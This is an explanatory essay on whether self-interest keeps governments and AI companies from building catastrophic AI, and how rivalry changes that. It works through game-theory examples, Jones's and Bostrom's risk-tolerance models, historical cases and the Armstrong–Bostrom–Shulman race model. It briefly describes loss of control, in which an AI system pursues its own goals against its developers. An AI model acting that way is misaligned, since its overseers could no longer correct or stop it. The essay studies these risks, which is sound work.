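# Whether Self-Interest Keeps Powerful Actors from Causing Catastrophe, and What Competition Does to It

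## The claim that self-interest prevents catastrophe, and the challenge from competition

The self-interest argument is the claim that powerful actors avoid causing catastrophes that would also ruin them. Applied to artificial intelligence, it is usually the prediction that governments and companies will not build a system likely to destroy everyone, including the people in charge. The usual reply is the competition argument, which holds that rivalry, above all between countries, removes the incentive to hold back because a rival would go ahead anyway. Both arguments start from self-interested actors but differ on what those actors would do.

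Versions of the self-interest argument appear in different contexts. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) remarks that most people, out of self-interest as well as on moral grounds, care much more about avoiding a near-term catastrophe than about how well the distant future goes. He uses this remark to judge which problems the wider world neglects, not to predict what AI companies will do, but the underlying premise is the same. GZERO Media (2025), introducing an interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, applied the idea to states, suggesting that governments might find common ground on stopping AI from taking over because doing so is in everyone's interest.

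### What the actors might build, and what they could lose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

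A superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at virtually all cognitive work. Rendall and his co-authors suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of field mice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, concede that the field has no agreed definition. Some models in the literature concern AGI and others superintelligence, but what matters most here is that in all of them the builder may be unable to control the result.

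Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The system need not be hostile. Rendall and colleagues worry most about harm as a by-product, as when a system pursues its own goals and uses up resources that people need. The self-interest argument depends on the damage reaching the builder, as it does when control is lost. A country aims its missiles at somebody else, but Roussel and colleagues point out that an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its developer as well as the rival.

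Three quantities recur in the models:

- The prize, **G**, is what an actor gains by being first with a safe system, compared with nobody building one.
- The loss, **D**, is what the same actor loses in a catastrophe, on the same scale as the prize.
- The risk, **p**, is the probability that building or deploying the system causes the catastrophe.

If an actor regards the catastrophe as ten times as bad as the prize is good, then D = 10G. Published models use different notation. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and write C for the cost of an uncontrolled system, so their C corresponds roughly to D/G. They assume that a country that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so p = 0.15. Abraham and colleagues use a single cost, c, which both countries bear if AGI arrives after either of them has taken the fast route. This cost combines the probability of catastrophe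 with the damage, so it is closest to pD.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

Set out in full, the self-interest argument needs four premises.

Premise 1: The actor would suffer the catastrophe.

Premise 2: The actor knows this.

Premise 3: The actor can prevent the catastrophe by holding back.

Premise 4: The actor values survival above the gain from going ahead.

Conclusion: The actor will hold back.

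Any of these premises can fail by itself. Premise 1 fails for a factory owner who poisons a river but lives upstream. Premise 2 has to cover the odds as well as the stakes, because a company leader may know that loss of control would kill her and still go ahead if she puts p at one in a million. Premise 4 has to mean that the danger outweighs the prize at the risk the actor perceives, since hardly anyone refuses all risk to their survival. Even driving to work carries some risk of death. For a lone actor who goes by expected value, the premise holds when pD exceeds (1 − p)G.

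The argument also implies that if someone builds a ruinous system anyway, at least one premise is false of that person. Premise 3 looks secure if the builder has no rivals, as does Premise 1 if the catastrophe would spare nobody. The remaining explanations are then that the builder is mistaken about the danger or is unusually willing to risk their own life for more power or money.

The competition argument is first an objection to Premise 3. If an actor halts but a rival keeps working on the same system, the catastrophe can still happen, and the actor will suffer it just the same. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this argument in terms of investment. Waiting is normally valuable because it protects an investor from a costly mistake, but it gives no such protection when a rival's mistake would ruin both. Tan is arguing against what he calls the "widely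 held intuition" that the prospect of a large enough disaster will restrain the race.

How far Premise 3 holds depends on replacement, the extent to which a rival would create the same risk if one actor held back. Holding back does not reduce the risk if the rival would create all of it, but it halves the risk if the rival would create only half.

An actor that halts may also lose the prize, because a rival that presses on will win it if the rival's system turns out to be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank whose commentary Roussel and colleagues cite, objected on this ground to a halt by the United States alone, which would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Strictly, this part of the competition argument bears on Premise 4. G compares winning with a world in which nobody builds anything, but an actor with a determined rival cannot bring about that world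 by halting. The rival may win instead, which for some actors is much worse than the status quo. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang imagine officials who must "risk omnicide or lose" and who take the risk.

Someone may accept the half of the competition argument that says a lone halt would do nothing for safety, but reject the other half and think that coming second would be quite tolerable. The modellers disagree about the value of second place. Tan sets it at approximately zero, whereas Abraham and colleagues give the second country a positive payoff, because it can adopt the technology once the first has developed it.

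The models simplify an actor's options to racing (pressing on at speed) or halting (stopping or slowing down for safety). The leader, or frontrunner, is the actor ahead, and the laggard is the actor behind. Their reasons for racing or halting may differ. Much also depends on whether the rivals share a jurisdiction, meaning a territory with its own lawmaker, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. A lawmaker can order every company in its territory to slow down at once, so that none falls behind the others. No lawmaker has that power over both the United States and China, which is why the competition argument relies so heavily on rivalry between countries.

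### Whose self-interest

"Powerful actors" can mean heads of government, states, company leaders or investors, and both arguments change depending on which is meant. Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping races, among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives.

States are the players in most of the formal models. Roussel and colleagues take a state's self-interest to be mainly survival, prosperity and position in the international system. But a state's decisions are made by the people who hold office, which Roussel and colleagues list among the limits of their model. In the United States, a ruling party also faces a presidential election every four years, and what helps the party before the next election may conflict with what is rational for the country over decades. A head of government would die in an extinction like any other citizen, but for a politician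 the prize can include re-election and a place in history.

Company leaders compete for market share, personal wealth and the prestige of building the technology first, and their rivals may work in the same city. They also have a stake in what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. For an investor, the worst possible financial outcome is losing the whole stake. Investors could also lose their lives in a catastrophe, but a fund that weighs only financial returns will treat a catastrophe that kills everyone the same as any other total loss of its investment.

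So the claim that "no country would risk its own destruction" omits important details: who makes the decision, what that person gains from going ahead, and whether the loss is death, which nobody can pass on to others, or something milder that falls mostly on other people.

### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Each rival's best choice depends on what the other does. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. The numbers in the table below and the two after it are invented. Higher is better, and your payoff comes first.

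| | Friend goes to the corner café | Friend goes to the station café |
|---|---|---|
| **You go to the corner café (your favourite)** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **You go to the station café (your friend's favourite)** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If you are both at the corner café, you would drop from 3 to 0 by leaving alone, and your friend would drop from 2 to 1 by doing the same. Neither of you moves, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if you are both at the station café. If you each sit alone at your favourite, either of you could do better by joining the other, so that outcome is unstable. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be anyone's ideal. The concept identifies which outcomes would last, but not which one you and your friend will reach.

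In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer a joint halt to a joint race. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately, and each has reason to betray the other. Two village bakers face the same problem if both would like to close on Sundays but either could take the other's customers by opening alone.

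| | Other baker closes | Other baker opens |
|---|---|---|
| **You close** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You open** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other baker closes on Sunday, you earn 4 by opening and 3 by closing. If the other baker opens, you earn 2 by opening and 1 by closing. You earn more by opening in either case, and so does the other baker, so you both open and earn 2 each when you could have earned 3 each by closing. Agreeing to close does not help much, because each of you would want to break the agreement even if you were sure the other would keep it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a by-law that fines bakers for Sunday trading.

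A stag hunt is a game in which each side prefers to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Similarly, two neighbours may need each other's help to mend a broken fence, while each could spend the morning gardening instead.

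| | Neighbour comes to the fence | Neighbour gardens |
|---|---|---|
| **You go to the fence** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **You garden** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here your best choice is to go to the fence if your neighbour comes and to garden if your neighbour stays away. Both of you going and both of you gardening are equilibria, though you both prefer the mended fence. If you think your neighbour will come with probability q, going to the fence is worth 3q on average and gardening is worth 2, so going is the better choice only if q is above two thirds. Two neighbours who each want the fence mended can therefore both end up gardening because neither was confident enough that the other would come.

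Abraham and colleagues call a game with this structure a coordination game. It can differ from a prisoner's dilemma by a single payoff. If opening alone were worth less than 3 to a baker, and the rest of that table stayed the same, the bakers would be in a stag hunt. The best reply to a rival who opens would still be to open, but the best reply to a rival who closes would now be to close.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

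People who argue about AI races often treat these three questions as one:

- Do the actors want to avoid the catastrophe?
- Would restraint by one of them avoid it?
- Can they restrain themselves together?

The neighbours show how much the answers can differ. Both want the fence mended, but the job takes both of them, and each has to trust the other to come. Knowing that both want it mended is therefore not enough to tell whether it will be.

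In its remark about common ground between governments, GZERO Media hopes that governments will line up behind an interest because everybody has it. But a shared wish to survive does not settle the question about joint restraint, on which that hope depends. The opposite mistake is to infer that stopping together is hopeless because stopping alone is futile. The critics whom Roussel and colleagues set out to answer can accept that states might be better off under a mutual moratorium. They object that each state would have an incentive to defect from it, as the bakers do and the neighbours do not.

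Governments that prefer a joint halt may still fail to achieve one. Roussel and colleagues take the critics' reasoning to imply that self-interest is necessary for a moratorium but not necessarily sufficient, since states could want one and still be unable to verify it. For Abraham and colleagues, the danger must also be common knowledge, meaning that each government recognises the risk, knows that the other recognises it, and knows that the other knows this. In every game they analyse, a country wants to accelerate once it believes that its rival will, so even a government that prefers a joint halt needs a way to see whether the other side has stopped.

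## How danger to oneself restrains a single decision-maker

An actor without rivals can prevent the catastrophe by holding back, so it only has to judge whether the prize is worth the danger.

### The highest risk worth taking

A lone actor who goes by expected value should go ahead only if the prize, weighted by the chance of success, exceeds the loss, weighted by the risk:

(1 − p)G > pD.

Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + D), and dividing by G + D gives the rule:

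p < G / (G + D).

The right-hand side is the highest risk the actor should accept. It depends only on how large the loss is compared with the prize.

| Loss compared with prize | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| D = G | 50% |
| D = 9G | 10% |
| D = 99G | 1% |
| D = 999G | 0.1% |

An actor who thinks the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as the prize would be good should go ahead at a risk of 8 per cent but not at 12 per cent. If the loss is finite, a small enough risk is still worth taking, so knowing that an actor wants to survive is not enough to predict what it will do.

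The rule compares going ahead now with never going ahead. An actor without rivals can also wait, and can have good reason to do so even when the risk is below the threshold. If D = 9G and the risk is 5 per cent, going ahead now is worth 0.95G − 0.45G = 0.5G. If a few years of safety work would cut the risk to 1 per cent, going ahead later is worth 0.99G − 0.09G = 0.9G, so the actor should wait unless it would lose more than 0.4G from the delay.

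### How economists fill in the numbers

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* when it would be right to continue with a technology that might make everyone much richer or kill everyone. Jones imagines a single planner who decides for the whole population and has no competitors.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones says he made up the risk figure. He values a year of life at about $250,000, based on the usual American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is about six times average yearly consumption, which is about $40,000. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. The planner should keep using AI until the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided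 by the yearly risk.

How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and the planner stops only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner should never start, whichever curvature Jones uses, because the planner would stop once a year of life was worth 5, and it is already worth 6.

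Jones's second model is easier to compare with the rule above because it has a single risk, which everyone faces when AI is adopted. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year. With AI, growth rises to 10 per cent. The table shows the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept, first if AI does not change the death rate and then if AI halves it.

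| Curvature of utility | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

These figures are equivalent to the lone actor's threshold. Jones computes each one as 1 minus the ratio of the value of life without AI to the value of life with it. He counts death as zero, so D is the whole value of life without AI, G is the improvement AI would bring, and his formula reduces to G/(G + D). A tolerated risk of 4.9 per cent means that the loss is about 19 times the gain, while a tolerated risk of 29 per cent means that it is about two and a half times the gain.

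The jump between the columns occurs because the ceiling limits the value of extra money but not of longer life. With a curvature of 3, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 2.6 per cent. But doubling lifespans adds years of life, which are also what the risk threatens. When Jones gives the future much more weight, keeping infinite consumption and a curvature of 3, the tolerated risk falls to 0.9 per cent if AI leaves lifespans the same but rises to 91 per cent if it halves the death rate.

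None of these percentages can be treated as a safe limit for AI. They range from about 1 to over 90 per cent, depending on assumptions about medicine and taste on which reasonable people differ. Economists also infer values like the $10 million figure from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, whereas Jones applies them to the death of everyone. He notes that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad as a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and they would tolerate less risk.

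### How much a selfish person should pay for safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. Jones again values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

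Jones's baseline puts the risk at 1 per cent over ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If people care nothing for future generations, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety every year, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large. Giving weight to one future generation, equal in number to the present population, raises the baseline figure to 29.5 per cent. When he draws the uncertain quantities at random 10 million times, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, though in a third of the draws it is zero.

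The baseline spending figure in the March 2025 version looks much too high for its own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 to each person at $10 million a life but costs $85,000. Jones's formula seems to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of cost included, the best baseline spending would be zero. Removing a 1 per cent risk would still be worth $100,000 to each person, since that value does not depend on the formula. A purely selfish citizen should therefore want to pay a great deal to remove such a risk, if there is an effective way to do it.

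Other economists and philosophers reach similar conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible, especially if the planner is patient and AI brings fast growth. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to the distant future, justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, governments already do less to avoid catastrophe than their own citizens' interests require, which weakens the case for relying on self-interest to prevent it.

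### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicists planning the American atomic bomb had to consider whether it might kill everyone, themselves included. Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, or hydrogen in the sea, and that the reaction would spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the research. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He wrote that the two men agreed never to make the bomb unless reliable calculations showed that it could not explode the air or the sea.

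Compton's statement is a clear expression of restraint, and he made it about a project that had a feared rival. In a 1959 article based on an interview with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Under the lone actor's rule, stopping at that threshold implies treating the loss as about 333,000 times as large as the prize.

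But the number is doubtful. Compton's memoir does not give it, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem in 1942, rejected the story. He thought the physics ruled out the reaction, so there was no probability to compare with a limit.

If Compton did set such a limit, fear for his own life cannot explain it, because a driver runs about the same three-in-a-million risk of dying on a trip of several hundred miles. Among the 2.3 billion or so people then alive, that risk comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Someone who cared only about the living could have accepted a far higher risk to end the war a week sooner. Compton himself spoke of the end of mankind, and a limit that low makes sense only for someone who cares about more than the people already born.

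The episode also never tested his resolve, because the calculations were reassuring and the project continued. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller issued their report on the question in August 1946, a year after the first explosion. They thought a runaway reaction unlikely but still recommended further work. We do not know what Compton and Oppenheimer would have done if the calculated chance had been one in a thousand.

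Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, tells a German version of the story in his memoir *Inside the Third Reich*. Werner Heisenberg had not given Speer a final answer on whether scientists could be certain of controlling a chain reaction. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. Speer writes that Hitler also joked that scientists might some day set the globe on fire, but said he would certainly not live to see it.

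Speer says Germany gave up its bomb project in 1942 because the physicists could not expect results for several years, too late for the war. He does not claim that this fear stopped it. He was writing long afterwards and had a reputation to repair, but if his account is accurate, even Hitler disliked the idea of destroying the world he ruled, though he took comfort in the thought that it would happen after his death.

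### Biological weapons

People often say that biological warfare is rare because a disease released on the enemy may also infect the attacker's own soldiers and civilians. When Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, it infected thousands of its own troops, by some accounts. The American programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, relied mostly on agents that do not pass easily from person to person, as one would expect of a state worried about infecting itself.

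If states had avoided biological weapons mainly for fear of infecting their own side, they should have been much readier to use anthrax, which hardly ever spreads between people. But they have hardly ever used anthrax in war either. Other explanations are that germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and that generals usually had better weapons. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay in favour of restraint, counts the 1975 Biological Weapons Convention among the cases in which countries gave up a dangerous technology. Sharpe attributes this to moral horror and fear of the weapons spreading, but concedes that the choice was relatively easy because nobody stood to make money and more effective weapons existed. The commercial incentive to build AI, by contrast, is enormous.

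The Soviet Union developed biological weapons despite the danger to itself. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to develop the weapons in secret. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme prepared smallpox and plague for use in war. Both are contagious, and countries were ending routine smallpox vaccination at the time. The programme continued even after anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people nearby.

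Soviet leaders never used these weapons in a war, and defenders of the self-interest argument can cite this in reply. But the reply depends on building a weapon and using it being separate decisions, as they are for germs and nuclear weapons. A government that has stockpiled smallpox can still decide not to use it. A government developing a system that might escape control during development or testing may never get to make that second decision. The people who died at Sverdlovsk also did not run the programme.

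### Why restraint can fail without a rival

In Jones's models, the size of the population does not affect the tolerated risk. Everyone gets the same share of the benefits and has one life to lose, so what is best for one person is best for all. This no longer holds if the people making the decision get a larger share of the benefits. Suppose that for most people the catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, so they would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. A company founder values her life as they value theirs, but success would also bring her a fortune and a place in history, which she values at eight times the ordinary benefit. Her total benefit is then nine times theirs and equal to her loss, so by her own values she should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent, even though everyone else would bear it too.

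The essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. It adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer. Suppose a founder will accept up to a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and her system carries a 60 per cent risk. She holds back, and nobody is in danger. If a new technique cuts the risk to 40 per cent, she goes ahead, and everyone faces a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

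The gap between private and social loss is widest when safety costs money. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States. A company with 5,000 staff that counted only their lives would value the same improvement at $500 million. If its shareholders also had $1 trillion to lose, they would add $10 billion. Out of self-interest, the company might then spend up to $10.5 billion on safety, about a three-thousandth of what the improvement is worth to Americans. If the losses fall short of death, the company can leave even more of them to others, as banks left part of their losses to taxpayers in 2008.

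Actors can also get p wrong. If D = 9G and an actor believes the risk is 5 per cent, it expects to gain half the value of the prize by going ahead. If the true risk is 20 per cent, its expected loss equals the value of the whole prize. Nobody knows the true risk from AI. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and the mean was above 10 per cent. Sharpe quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. With a curvature of 2, Jones's planner would reject any risk in that range if AI brought only growth, but accept it if AI also halved the death rate. So when a developer carries on despite admitting to a risk of this size, we cannot infer that competition is forcing it to, because it may expect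 large medical benefits from AI.

A short horizon has much the same effect as underestimating the risk. Suppose the danger from a system is spread evenly over 20 years, and the politician who approves it cares only about the four years before the next election. He counts only a fifth of the risk, so if the most he will accept is 10 per cent, he will approve a system with a total risk of up to 50 per cent, even though he would probably be alive for most of the 20 years.

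People who think further ahead can be less restrained if they want to enjoy the benefits themselves. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher long known for his warnings about AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. They would then lose 40 years if superintelligence killed them and gain 1,360 if it didn't, so by the lone actor's rule, going ahead raises life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below 97 per cent.

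A sane person might still refuse a 97 per cent risk, because everyone would almost certainly die at once and average life expectancy stays high only through a small chance of living for many centuries. The threshold also depends heavily on how impatient people are. If they discount each future year by 3 per cent relative to the year before, and their chance of dying stays constant from year to year, it falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. With the same discounting, the threshold for someone with only ten years left is about 76 per cent, so an ageing leader may have a selfish reason to hurry that a younger one lacks. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold without discounting would be 33 per cent.

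When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, waiting is often best, usually for less than a decade. If the risk is extremely high and safety makes no progress, the best choice in his model is never to go ahead. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But this is still a much weaker restraint than the self-interest argument implies. The people in his model are perfectly rational, care about their own survival above everything else and have no rivals, yet they will often accept a risk of extinction that most governments would call intolerable.

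### Barnett's case that self-preservation is enough

The most direct defence of the self-interest argument in this debate is a comment Matthew Barnett posted on 11 May 2025 under Sharpe's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett is an AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating labour, so he has a stake in the outcome. Sharpe had written that everyone might privately think the race was madness while nobody wanted to be the one urging caution. Barnett denied that AI developers face this kind of coordination problem.

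Barnett points out that an unsafe system would kill the engineers and investors who built it, and that companies such as Google and OpenAI would lose billions of dollars in equity. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach people well beyond the winning company. Because the gains and losses are spread so widely, he argues, a company weighing its own interests already takes into account a large part of society's. He cites Jones's model in support and concludes that companies press on because they disagree about the size of the risk and the value of growth, not because they are trapped in a race they would all like to stop.

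Later in the discussion, Barnett qualifies his position. He accepts that a small lead can make the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy, and that AI would advance more slowly without competition. But he doubts that competition pushes the pace far above what would be best for society, and points out that export controls, tariffs and regulation slow it down.

Barnett is right that a race can have innocent causes. The risk that Jones finds tolerable varies so much with the assumptions that two well-informed people could disagree about whether to build the same system. Barnett has his own reasons to favor speed. He has written that many members of his family could be spared death or serious illness if AI speeds up medicine, but will probably die first if it arrives many years late. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) defends faster development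 mainly by its benefits to the billions of people now alive. Someone with these views would want to move quickly even if no other company existed.

But Jones's model cannot show that competition is weak, because it assumes a single planner who chooses for everyone and has no rivals. Jones does not draw Barnett's conclusion. In his 2025 paper, he writes that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities" (effects on others that the companies do not bear) and that the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient" (some people could be better off with nobody worse off). Barnett's concession about bankruptcy is also hard to reconcile with his picture of widely shared benefits. Patients everywhere may gain from a cure whichever company's system finds it, but the winner gets most of the profits and prestige, which the founder in the earlier example was willing to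 risk so much for.

Barnett has also observed that even the perpetrators of genocide have almost always aimed to destroy rival groups, not themselves. This is good evidence that hardly anyone would cause extinction on purpose. It is much weaker evidence that people wouldn't cause it by accident, which is how AI developers would cause it in the scenario under debate.

Barnett proposed a test of his view. If companies truly wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they should be lobbying for slower progress internationally while they race. He knew of no such lobbying in 2025, but the evidence changed the next year. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).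 By September, executives as well as researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Employees do not set company policy, and an executive gives up much less by making a public appeal than by halting work. A company might also ask for rules it expects to hurt its competitors more. Still, this is roughly the behaviour that Barnett said would count against him. It also fits the research described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which suggests that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to give up safety for speed. If companies raced only because they thought the risk acceptable, those that changed their minds would slow down on their own. The executives in the September report see the danger and want the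 whole field to slow down, but do not believe they can safely do so alone.

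## How rivals trade safety for speed

Testing an AI system and fixing the problems found takes time. A developer without rivals loses only that time, but one in a race may also lose the race to a less careful developer. Tan calls this loss from safety work an "alignment tax", where alignment means the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

Between the extremes of racing and halting, a developer can choose how much testing to do. In several models where each rival decides how careful to be, precaution lowers the risk for everyone but also lowers the careful rival's chance of winning.

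Suppose two companies are equally likely to build AGI first, and the winner's system carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each company values winning safely at 100, a safe win by the other at 20 and a catastrophe at 0, so each has an expected value of 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 54. By skipping some tests, a company could raise its chance of winning to 60 per cent, though its system would then carry a 15 per cent risk. If it does this alone, its expected value rises to 58.2. But the other company has the same incentive, and if both skip the tests, their chances of winning are equal again and each expects only 51. Neither will resume the tests alone, because its expected value would fall to 46.2. With these invented numbers, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

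### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how far this kind of corner-cutting would go. The paper began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models build on it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because those teams never finish their AIs.

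The value of µ determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is 10, the gap in skill between two teams can be as large as 10, while dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by taking fewer precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues use the same scale of payoffs but also let countries choose a moratorium.

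For a team with full enmity (e = 1), a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival, so the team has no reason to fear a disaster that a winning rival causes. The self-interest argument, by contrast, assumes that actors fear catastrophe above all. Teams with lower enmity come closer to that assumption. With e = 0.1, losing leaves a team 0.1 worse off than winning, and a disaster leaves it a further 0.9 worse off.

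How careful the teams are in equilibrium depends on what they know. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases.

When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, a small cut in a team's safety level, s, raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), and the teams take full precautions if µ/(en) is 1 or more.

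**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they are likely to win anyway.

When every team knows every team's capability and the strongest leads the next by Δ, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level s only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning this way gives the runner-up an expected utility of just under s − Δ at best, while losing gives it (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking only if es is greater than Δ, so the leader can set its safety level at Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

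Suppose there are two teams with full enmity (n = 2, e = 1) and µ = 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each sets its safety level at s = 2/2 = 1, and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent.

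The teams themselves lose from this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, gives a formula for each one's expected payoff. Here that payoff is 0.5 if the teams know nothing, 0.33 if they know their own capabilities, and 0.29 if they know everything. Each team wins half the time in all three cases, so the extra risk gains them nothing on average.

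### More teams, more enmity and more knowledge

The table gives the chance of disaster for the same case, then with less enmity and then with more teams. The value of µ is 2 throughout.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

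Lower enmity never raises the chance of catastrophe in this model, because a team that minds losing less has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between rivals, sharing technology and merging projects.

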